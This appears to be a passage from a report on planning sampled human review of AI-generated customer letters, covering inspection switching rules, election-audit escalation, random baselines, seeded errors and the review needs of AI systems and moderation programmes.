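SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* sets out when to change the level of inspection. Inspectors tighten inspection when two batches fail within five or fewer consecutive batches, and return to normal after five consecutive batches pass. If five batches fail under tightened inspection, sampling stops. After a long run of good batches, inspectors reduce inspection until one batch fails.

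Under these rules, an organisation may reduce inspection because its reviewers are missing errors. Suppose a batch is accepted if reviewers find at most one error in the sample. Each accepted batch adds two points to a score, a failed batch resets it to zero, and 30 points allow reduced inspection, so reaching that threshold from zero takes 15 accepted batches in a row. If reviewers read 1,000 letters from each weekly batch and the error rate stays at 0.1 percent, the chance that 15 batches in a row pass is 1 percent if reviewers catch every error, 14 percent if they catch 60 percent, and 57 percent if they catch 30 percent. Because missed errors make reduced inspection more likely, the organisation should require a recent test of its reviewers with seeded errors before reducing inspection.

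The rules are also slow when batches are weekly. At a catch rate of 60 percent, a fault that raises the error rate to 0.4 percent would take about three weeks to trigger tightened inspection. The standard's predecessor, the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), warns that its plans do not suit processes with only a few defects per million.

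ISO's scheme is meant to put "economic and psychological pressure" on suppliers, since a rejected batch costs them money. Holding back letters puts no such pressure on a language model, so somebody in the organisation has to be responsible for finding and correcting the cause.

### How election audits escalate

Dodge's plan and the ISO rules increase checking when there is evidence of a problem, whereas risk-limiting audits of elections keep checking until there is evidence that nothing is seriously wrong. According to the Carter Center, auditors compare a random sample of paper ballots with the reported outcome and stop if the evidence for that outcome is strong enough. If it isn't, they draw more ballots and may eventually count every ballot by hand.

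The risk limit is the largest acceptable chance that the audit will confirm a wrong outcome, for example 5 percent. Auditors can use the betting method described earlier. UC Berkeley's *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits* covers an older, related method, Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Suppose the reported winner of a two-candidate race has 60 percent of the votes. To test the claim that the race was a tie, auditors multiply their money by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for each sampled ballot for the winner and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for each one for the loser. With a 5 percent risk limit, they reject the tie and stop once they have 20 times their starting money.

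When the reported result is right, the audit checks about 150 ballots on average. If the winner had only 52 percent, it would check about 3,800. The number of ballots therefore depends on how close the race is, whereas audits of a fixed percentage often count too many or too few, as *Best Practices* points out. *Best Practices* adds that a risk-limiting audit never overturns a correct outcome, so a false alarm leads only to extra counting.

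An AI review could apply the same burden of proof to a group with a confirmed error. Suppose 2,000 unsent letters cite the same fee table as a wrong letter. The organisation holds them all and releases them only if reviewers can reject the claim that at least 10 percent are wrong. If that claim were true and reviewers caught 60 percent of errors, a letter would look correct at most 94 percent of the time. Reviewers therefore keep a score that starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1/0.94 for each letter that passes. After 49 passes, the score reaches the 20 needed to reject the claim. If reviewers find another error first, the score falls to zero and they read the whole group. Rejecting the claim that at least 1 percent are wrong would take 498 passes.

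Two features of election audits don't apply to checks of AI output. Verified Voting's *What is a Risk-Limiting Audit?* (2022) explains that the audits check the result of a contest, not individual districts or machines. Also, a few misread ballots rarely change who won, but every wrong letter can harm a customer. An organisation therefore has to set an error limit for each group.

The other difference is that a full review of letters is less reliable than a full hand count of votes. Appel and Stark (2020) acknowledge that hand counts can also contain errors, but a mark on a ballot is usually easier to judge than a letter whose facts are in another file. Because reviewers miss errors even when they read everything, the last stage of escalation needs a better check as well as a larger one, such as comparing every letter with the corrected fee table.

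### A ladder for AI output

An organisation can order its responses by the cost of a false alarm. The triggers below suit the running example, where the catch rate is 60 percent and each missed error costs $100.

| Step | Trigger | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the error | Any flag | One more reading |
| Search its group | A confirmed error, or a cumulative-sum alarm | About 160 readings |
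| Hold back pending letters | A confirmed error | A delay for one group |
| Look back | A second error in the group, or a known shared cause | Reading old letters |
| Recall | More than a 5% chance that a sent letter is wrong | Needless corrections |
| Stop the system | Two errors among 60 letters from other groups | A delay for every letter |

A second person should confirm the flag on the same day, before anyone searches for related errors or recalls any letters. There are about 13 flags a week, so this takes little time. If the error is real, reviewers then read the template's other 99 letters, plus 60 letters that the same model version wrote from other templates. Checks catch about 0.6 real errors a week, so these searches use roughly a tenth of the 1,000 weekly readings. If a cumulative-sum alarm goes off and the errors have no obvious group in common, reviewers can start with the groups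 that contain the most recent errors.

Once the error is confirmed, the template's unsent letters should wait while reviewers search. With ρ at 0.1, each has about a 10 percent chance of being wrong, so at $100 per wrong letter, sending one carries an expected loss of about $10. Before confirmation, the chance that the next letter is wrong is about 0.6 percent, and the expected loss is about $0.60. Holding letters at that stage makes sense if delaying one for a few hours costs less than $0.60, or if an error would be unusually harmful.

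An organisation need not finish a batch before acting on the errors it finds. Under the US Department of Defense's 1989 standard, when a sample reaches the rejection number during production, the part already completed is rejected. The manufacturer then has to find and correct the cause before starting a new batch.

### Looking back and recalling

When a second error turns up, reviewers look back through older letters to find when the fault began. Occasionally the second error is a coincidence. If errors were scattered, reading 99 more letters from a template would turn one up about 6 percent of the time, or about twice a year at this rate of searches.

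The last letter that a reviewer passed is a poor starting point for finding other affected letters. If half of a template's letters are wrong and reviewers catch 60 percent of errors, they still pass 70 percent of the letters they read from it. A fault that produces 50 wrong letters a week can go unnoticed for ten weeks or more, so the organisation should keep letters and their version records for considerably longer.

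The quickest way to find when a fault began is to start with the change log and read letters from just before and just after the latest change to the template, its sources or the model. If the log doesn't help, reviewers can test letters from a week in the middle of the suspect period and halve the period each time, which narrows 26 weeks to one in about five tests. Halving works only if the fault has been present continuously since it began.

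Checking ten letters per test is enough for a fault that spoils half the letters, because it reveals the fault 97 percent of the time. If the fault spoils only 10 percent, checking ten letters reveals it 46 percent of the time, and a week counts as known to be good only after checking 49 letters without finding an error.

Some inspection plans automatically include a short look-back. *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, by Derman, Johns and Lieberman, changes the rule for what to do after an error. Hryniewicz describes one version in which inspectors check the entire segment from which they drew the wrong item. If a reviewer draws one letter from every 100 in a list sorted by template, that segment is mostly letters from the same template. For administrative work, *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes checking every record from a bad period and redoing the wrong ones.

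A recall costs more than a check because the organisation has to contact customers, and it may also alarm people whose letters were correct. If a correction costs $5 in total and prevents $100 of harm when the letter is wrong, it is worthwhile when the chance of an error exceeds 5 percent. Where the harm has already happened, a correction prevents less, so the threshold is higher.

Reading the old letters first makes the recall more precise, but reviewers may still miss errors. If they read all 100 letters from a bad template and recognise 30 of the 50 errors, 20 of the 70 letters they pass (29 percent) are still wrong, so it is worth sending corrections for all 70 as well. Once the cause is known, a program may do better by finding every letter that gives the deadline as 14 days.

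### Stopping and restarting

Stopping the whole system makes sense when the fault isn't confined to one group, so reviewers also read 60 letters from other templates. Finding two or more errors there is grounds for stopping. At the normal error rate, this rule would cause a false alarm in only about 0.06 percent of searches, or roughly once in 50 years. If a fault spoils 10 percent of all letters, reviewers will find at least two errors 88 percent of the time. Stopping after one error would catch 98 percent of such faults but would cause a false alarm about once a year.

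The cost of delay determines which trigger is better. A fault of this size produces about 1,430 wrong letters a day, or $143,000 of harm. A stop delays about 14,300 letters a day. If each delayed letter costs $1, a one-day stop is worthwhile when the chance of a system-wide fault is above 10 percent. For letters that could cause severe harm, a single confirmed error may be reason enough to stop. Returning to the previous model version or template may avoid the delay if the older version doesn't have the same fault.

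A restart should depend on fixing the cause, because a run of correct letters can occur by chance. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1916* allows a return from tightened to normal inspection only when the manufacturer has corrected the cause and five consecutive batches have passed. After a complete stop, it requires inspection to resume at the tightened level. The equivalent for letters is to correct the template, regenerate the letters on hold, and read every new one until 49 in a row are correct.

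## What does a complete review plan look like?

A plan for the running example has to divide 1,000 readings a week among several uses and specify what happens when a reviewer finds an error. It also needs numbers that a new review team can only guess. Every value in this table is assumed.

| Assumed quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Catch rate | 60% for every kind of error |
| Cost of a wrong letter | $100, or $1,000 if it states an appeal deadline |
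| Letters that state appeal deadlines | 10,000 of 100,000 |
| Recorded changes to templates, sources, instructions or the model | 5 a week |
| Letters the automated check flags | 1,000 a week, 4% of them wrong |
| Hidden faults, which neither a flag nor a change record points to | One every 20 weeks |
| Sending time | Each evening, after the day's checks |

### Losses, causes and the random baseline

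The organisation first decides how many wrong letters it will tolerate per fault. Suppose it accepts an average of 300 for ordinary letters and 120 for appeal letters. By the formula f = 1/(s × L), reviewers then have to read at least 0.56 percent of ordinary letters and 1.4 percent of appeal letters.

The plan then lists everything that many letters share: the template, source documents, instructions, model version and servers. For each item, the list shows who can change it and where that person records the change. It also marks the items that outsiders can change without telling anyone, such as a fee table on another department's website. Each letter's record includes the version of every item used to produce the letter.

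The random baseline is the only protection against hidden faults. If all 1,000 readings went to it, a hidden fault would produce an average of 167 wrong letters by the time reviewers caught one. Moving 400 readings to flagged letters raises that average to 278, but reviewers then catch about ten scattered errors a week in those letters.

| Baseline | Flagged letters read | Wrong letters per hidden fault | Average per week | Errors caught among flagged letters per week |
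|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 167 | 8.3 | 0 |
| 600 | 400 | 278 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| 200 | 800 | 833 | 41.7 | 19.2 |

Cutting the baseline from 1,000 to 600 adds 5.6 wrong letters a week but prevents 9.6. A further cut to 200 prevents another 9.6 a week but adds 27.8.

The best baseline is the one at which its last check saves as many wrong letters as one more flagged letter would. With b baseline checks, an extra one saves about λN/(s × b²) wrong letters a week, where λ is the number of hidden faults a week and N the number of letters. An extra flagged letter saves w × s, where w is the share of flagged letters that are wrong. The two are equal at

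b = √(λN/w) / s.

With the assumed values, b is 589, which the plan rounds to 600.

### The other 400 readings

| Use | Readings a week | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 600 | Catches a hidden fault after 278 wrong letters on average |
| Extra random checks of appeal letters | 100 | Lowers that figure to 104 for appeal letters |
| First letters after a recorded change | 50 | Usually catches a large fault on its first day |
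| Flagged letters | 100 | Catches 2.4 scattered errors |
| Seeded errors | 50 | Measures the catch rate and may raise it |
| Follow-up on errors found | 100 | Shows whether an error has company |

The baseline already includes about 60 appeal letters, so the extra checks bring the total to 160, or 1.6 percent of all appeal letters. For errors ten times as harmful, the square-root rule would give a total of 182.

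The 50 readings after recorded changes may prevent the most errors per reading in the plan. Reviewers read ten letters after each change, which gives them a 97 percent chance of revealing a fault that spoils half the letters. If one such fault starts every 20 weeks, the 1,000 readings done in that time would prevent about 270 wrong letters, whereas 1,000 readings of flagged letters catch 24 errors. The ten letters have to use whatever changed. The Claude Code bug, for example, affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, so checking ten fresh sessions would not have revealed it.

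Using 50 readings for seeded errors leaves 950 for real letters. The seeds reduce the expected number of wrong letters if they raise the catch rate from 60 percent to more than about 63 percent, assuming the 50 readings are taken evenly from all other uses. If all 50 would otherwise have gone to the baseline, the catch rate has to reach 65 percent before the seeds reduce the damage from hidden faults. The probe experiment produced a larger rise, but it used about four times as many known targets per reading.

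Even if seeds don't raise the catch rate, they make the reviewers' results easier to interpret. Choi and colleagues point out that if reviewers' reliability is unknown, a single human verdict per output generally can't establish a system's accuracy. Examples with known answers, such as seeds, make it possible to correct for reviewers' mistakes. Four weeks of seeds would measure a 60 percent catch rate to within about seven percentage points, if the seeds are varied enough to count as independent.

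Whether 1,000 readings is the right total depends on how long each reading takes. Reading another flagged letter prevents an average of $2.40 of harm. If we assume that checking a letter against the customer's file takes five minutes and a reviewer costs $30 an hour, each reading costs $2.50. At that cost, 1,000 is about right. At the $0.25 per check used in earlier examples, the organisation should read all the flagged letters and also enlarge the baseline.

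### Triggers written in advance

The escalation ladder from the previous section needs one change. A full search takes about 160 readings, and flagged letters alone yield 2.4 confirmed errors a week, so searching after each one would take more than a third of the 1,000 weekly readings. When a confirmed error is in a flagged letter, reviewers therefore read only ten more letters from its template. They start the full search and hold the template's unsent letters only if at least one of those ten is also wrong. After a confirmed error in any other check, they do both immediately. The second readings that confirm errors add about 14 a week to the 1,000.

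If reviewers catch fewer than 100 of 200 seeded errors in four weeks, the organisation also recalculates the baseline with the lower catch rate.

Follow-up takes about 90 readings a week on average. When a week needs more, the extra readings come out of those set aside for flagged letters, never out of the baseline.

Each trigger also needs a named person who has to act on it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, collected problems from three workshops and 87 papers. One participant said it was often unclear what the plan was once someone detected an anomaly.

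The rule that someone must fix the cause before a restart also matters for AI agents. Wang and colleagues found that in 56 of their 95 failed runs, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again after returning to an earlier state.

### What a clean week allows the organisation to say

Even with 100 wrong letters in the batch, reviewers find no error in the 600 baseline letters about 70 percent of the time. The plan fixes the wording for such a week before anyone sees the results:

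"Reviewers found no error in 600 letters drawn at random. If they recognise 60 percent of errors, we are 95 percent confident that at most 0.83 percent of this week's letters were wrong."

That still allows for 830 wrong letters. For appeal letters, 160 clean checks give a limit of 3.1 percent, or about 310 letters. To claim that at most 0.1 percent of letters were wrong, the organisation would need about 5,000 clean baseline checks. Those would take more than eight weeks, and the claim would cover only the letters from those weeks. A clean week doesn't show that every template works, or that next week's letters will be as good.

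### Three test weeks

Each of these weeks has 100 wrong letters. The results are averages under the assumed values.

In the scattered week, the errors have no common cause and the automated check flags 80 of them. Reviewers read a tenth of the flagged letters and catch about five of the eight errors in that tenth. The random checks catch 0.4 errors on average. About 95 wrong letters go out. Reviewers read ten more letters from each affected template and usually find no errors, so nobody holds a template or recalls a letter. In about 5 percent of such weeks, a second error turns up in the same template by coincidence and triggers a needless look-back.

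In the second test week, 50 errors are scattered and 50 come from one template. On Monday morning another department changes its fee table without telling anyone, and half of the template's letters, about seven a day, now state the wrong fee. The check compares fees with the payment system and flags 80 percent of these letters. Reviewers catch the first after an average of 19 wrong letters, in less than three days. Ten more letters from the template reveal another error 97 percent of the time, and the rest of that day's letters are held back. By then about 16 letters with the wrong fee have gone out, and their recipients get a correction. There is a 7 percent chance that reviewers catch none of the wrong fees that week.

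In the third, the other department changes a deadline instead of a fee. The check does not compare deadlines, so it flags none of the 50 wrong letters. Only the baseline can find them, and it has about a 17 percent chance of doing so within the week. On average the fault lasts between five and six weeks and produces 278 wrong letters, nearly all of which go out. About one in 20 such faults lasts about 17 weeks or longer and produces at least 830 wrong letters.

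| | Scattered errors | Fault that the flags see | Fault that the flags miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors sent that week | 95 | 47 | 47 |
| Time until reviewers catch the fault | No fault | 2.7 days | 5.6 weeks |
| Wrong letters from the fault sent by then | None | 16 | About 275 |
| Errors the team records in the first week | 5 | 5 or more | 3 |

In the records, the week with the hidden fault looks like the best of the three, because the fault has replaced errors that the flags would have found. If the baseline happens to be clean, the clean-week statement is also true, because only 0.1 percent of the letters are wrong, well below 0.83 percent. But the statement does not help the customers of one template, half of whom have the wrong deadline.

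If the department had reported its change, reviewers would have read ten of the template's letters on Monday, with a 97 percent chance of catching either fault before any letter went out. Even with 1,000 baseline checks, detection would have taken more than three weeks on average. Persuading other departments to announce their changes could therefore help more in a situation like the third week's than adding baseline checks.

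### The assumptions that matter most

The number of hidden faults and the catch rate have the largest effect on the baseline.

| Changed assumption | Wrong letters per hidden fault with 600 checks | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 278 | 589 |
| Catch rate of 30% | 556 | 1,179 |
| One hidden fault every 5 weeks | 278 | 1,179 |
| One hidden fault every 80 weeks | 278 | 295 |
| 8% of flagged letters wrong | 278 | 417 |

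If the best baseline is above 1,000, the whole budget should go to random checks, and even that is too little. The organisation can use seeds to learn within a month or two whether the catch rate is nearer 30 or 60 percent, at least for the kinds of error the seeds contain. Learning how often hidden faults start takes far longer. Three new faults in a year are compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 a year, and so with a best baseline of anywhere from about 290 to 1,080. Until the organisation knows more, a baseline of 600 is a reasonable compromise.

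The share of faults that start with a recorded change matters almost as much, because it determines whether the 50 change checks are the most valuable readings or little better than random ones. The overall error rate hardly affects the baseline because it does not appear in the formula for wrong letters per fault. A higher rate does mean more follow-up work.

The harm done by an appeal error mainly affects which letters get the random checks. If such an error did 100 times the harm of an ordinary one, instead of ten times, the square-root rule would assign 368 of the 700 random checks to appeal letters.

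### Equal accuracy, unequal review

An organisation can't keep the same review plan for a new model just because the model is as accurate as the old one. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and stated its confidence. A rule accepted the confident answers and sent the others to a clinician.

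The researchers aimed for 76 percent of final answers to be right. For each system, they chose a confidence threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half. A system passed only if the lower end of a 95 percent confidence bound reached the target. No clinicians took part. The researchers assumed that 90 percent of cases sent to a clinician would end with the right answer.

On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5 percent. To pass, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2 percent of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6 percent. Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.60 for GPT-5.4.

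The gap depends heavily on the assumed quality of the reviewers:

| Assumed success of human review | GPT-5.4 cases reviewed | Sonnet 5 cases reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

With perfect reviewers, the two systems need almost the same amount of review. Planning tools often assume that reviewers are perfect. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), for example, assumes perfect human labels to keep the effects of the threshold and review budget clear. In the hospital test, this assumption would have hidden most of the difference between the systems.

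The exact percentages are less reliable than the general point. Some systems used only a few distinct confidence values, so a small change in the threshold could send many more cases to review. Qwen-3.7-Plus was as accurate as MiniMax-M3 and ranked its answers better, but it needed review of 61.9 percent of cases, compared with 33.9 percent for MiniMax-M3, because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target. The 76 percent target is also far from the 99.9 percent of the letters, and confidence gives no warning of the letters' hidden faults.

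The test does offer a good routine for changing a plan. GLM-5.2 seemed to need the least review, at 10.9 percent. Its estimated reliability on the new cases was 76.2 percent, but it failed because the lower bound was only 72.5 percent. Chatrath and colleagues require fresh cases for any rule that someone adjusts after seeing such a result. They also require a new test after a change to the model or its tools, but only a new calculation from existing records after a change in assumptions. For the letters, a new estimate of harm would mean recalculating the table of readings. A new model would mean testing the automated check again, because the check may be better at flagging the old model's errors.

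### Review programmes in use

Content platforms provide some of the clearest public examples of sampled checks on automated decisions. Meta has people label samples of its enforcement actions, such as removed posts, and calculates precision, the share of actions that were correct, with a 95 percent interval. It acknowledges that labellers sometimes mark correct actions as wrong and wrong ones as correct, so two people may review the same sample, with a third to break ties. In the plan for the letters, a second person reads only flagged letters. This removes false alarms but can't recover errors that the first reader passed, so the plan has to use seeds to measure how often that happens.

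Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an average precision of around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, which means about nine in 100 actions on Facebook were mistaken. Errors that common are much easier to measure than the errors in the letters. A random sample of about 3,150 independent actions would estimate a 9 percent mistake rate to within one percentage point, but the same number of letters would contain about three errors.

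Even when precision is high, mistakes can affect many people. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) describes a second measure, the estimated number of posts that its systems or reviewers wrongly removed. At 91 percent precision, a million removals would include 90,000 mistakes. Neither figure covers harmful posts that nobody removed. Meta tracks those through prevalence. In the letters example, the equivalent is errors in the unflagged pile.

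Better measurement can make performance look worse. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) showed an apparent rise in the prevalence of nudity on Instagram because Meta had become better at measuring it, not because people saw more of it. The letters' recorded error rate would also rise if seeds improved the catch rate. Meta's figures may shift again, since its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence in the next reports. Running the old and new methods on the same sample for a while would show how much of any change comes from the method.

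Social Media Today reported that TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8 percent of violating content in the EU without human review in the second half of 2025, and that 97.6 percent of their decisions were correct. With about 112 million removals in that period, a 2.4 percent error rate among the automated ones would mean roughly 2.5 million mistakes. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2 percent accuracy for its moderation systems in the first half of the year, but the two accuracy figures may not measure the same thing, so they don't establish that performance declined.

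The European Commission lists the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation among the information that platforms must publish under EU law, and the first reports in a common format were due in February 2026. A published error rate is hard to judge unless the platform also states how it sampled decisions. For example, a platform that counted only successful appeals as errors would miss every mistake that nobody contested.

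Comparable figures from public bodies are harder to find, and some of those bodies lack the staff for review. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture described keeping a human in the AI loop as "untenable" due to cuts (Will, 2026).

The NIST report does not prescribe a review rate either. Rao and colleagues found no trusted standards for monitoring AI systems in use. Their open questions include how often to monitor and how to balance automated and human checks. Workshop participants asked for thresholds that would trigger a review or correction, and complained that they had too little reliable data on which outputs are right. For the letters, the written triggers and seeded errors address those two problems, but the thresholds are based on assumed costs and catch rates.

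In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose a system for submarine crews that would hide low-risk security alerts from a busy operator. It would keep every hidden alert for later audit and regularly make the operator review a sample of cases, two features it shares with the plan for the letters. Unlike that plan, it would also reduce the number of alerts when the operator is overloaded. Nobody has yet tested whether the design improves detection.
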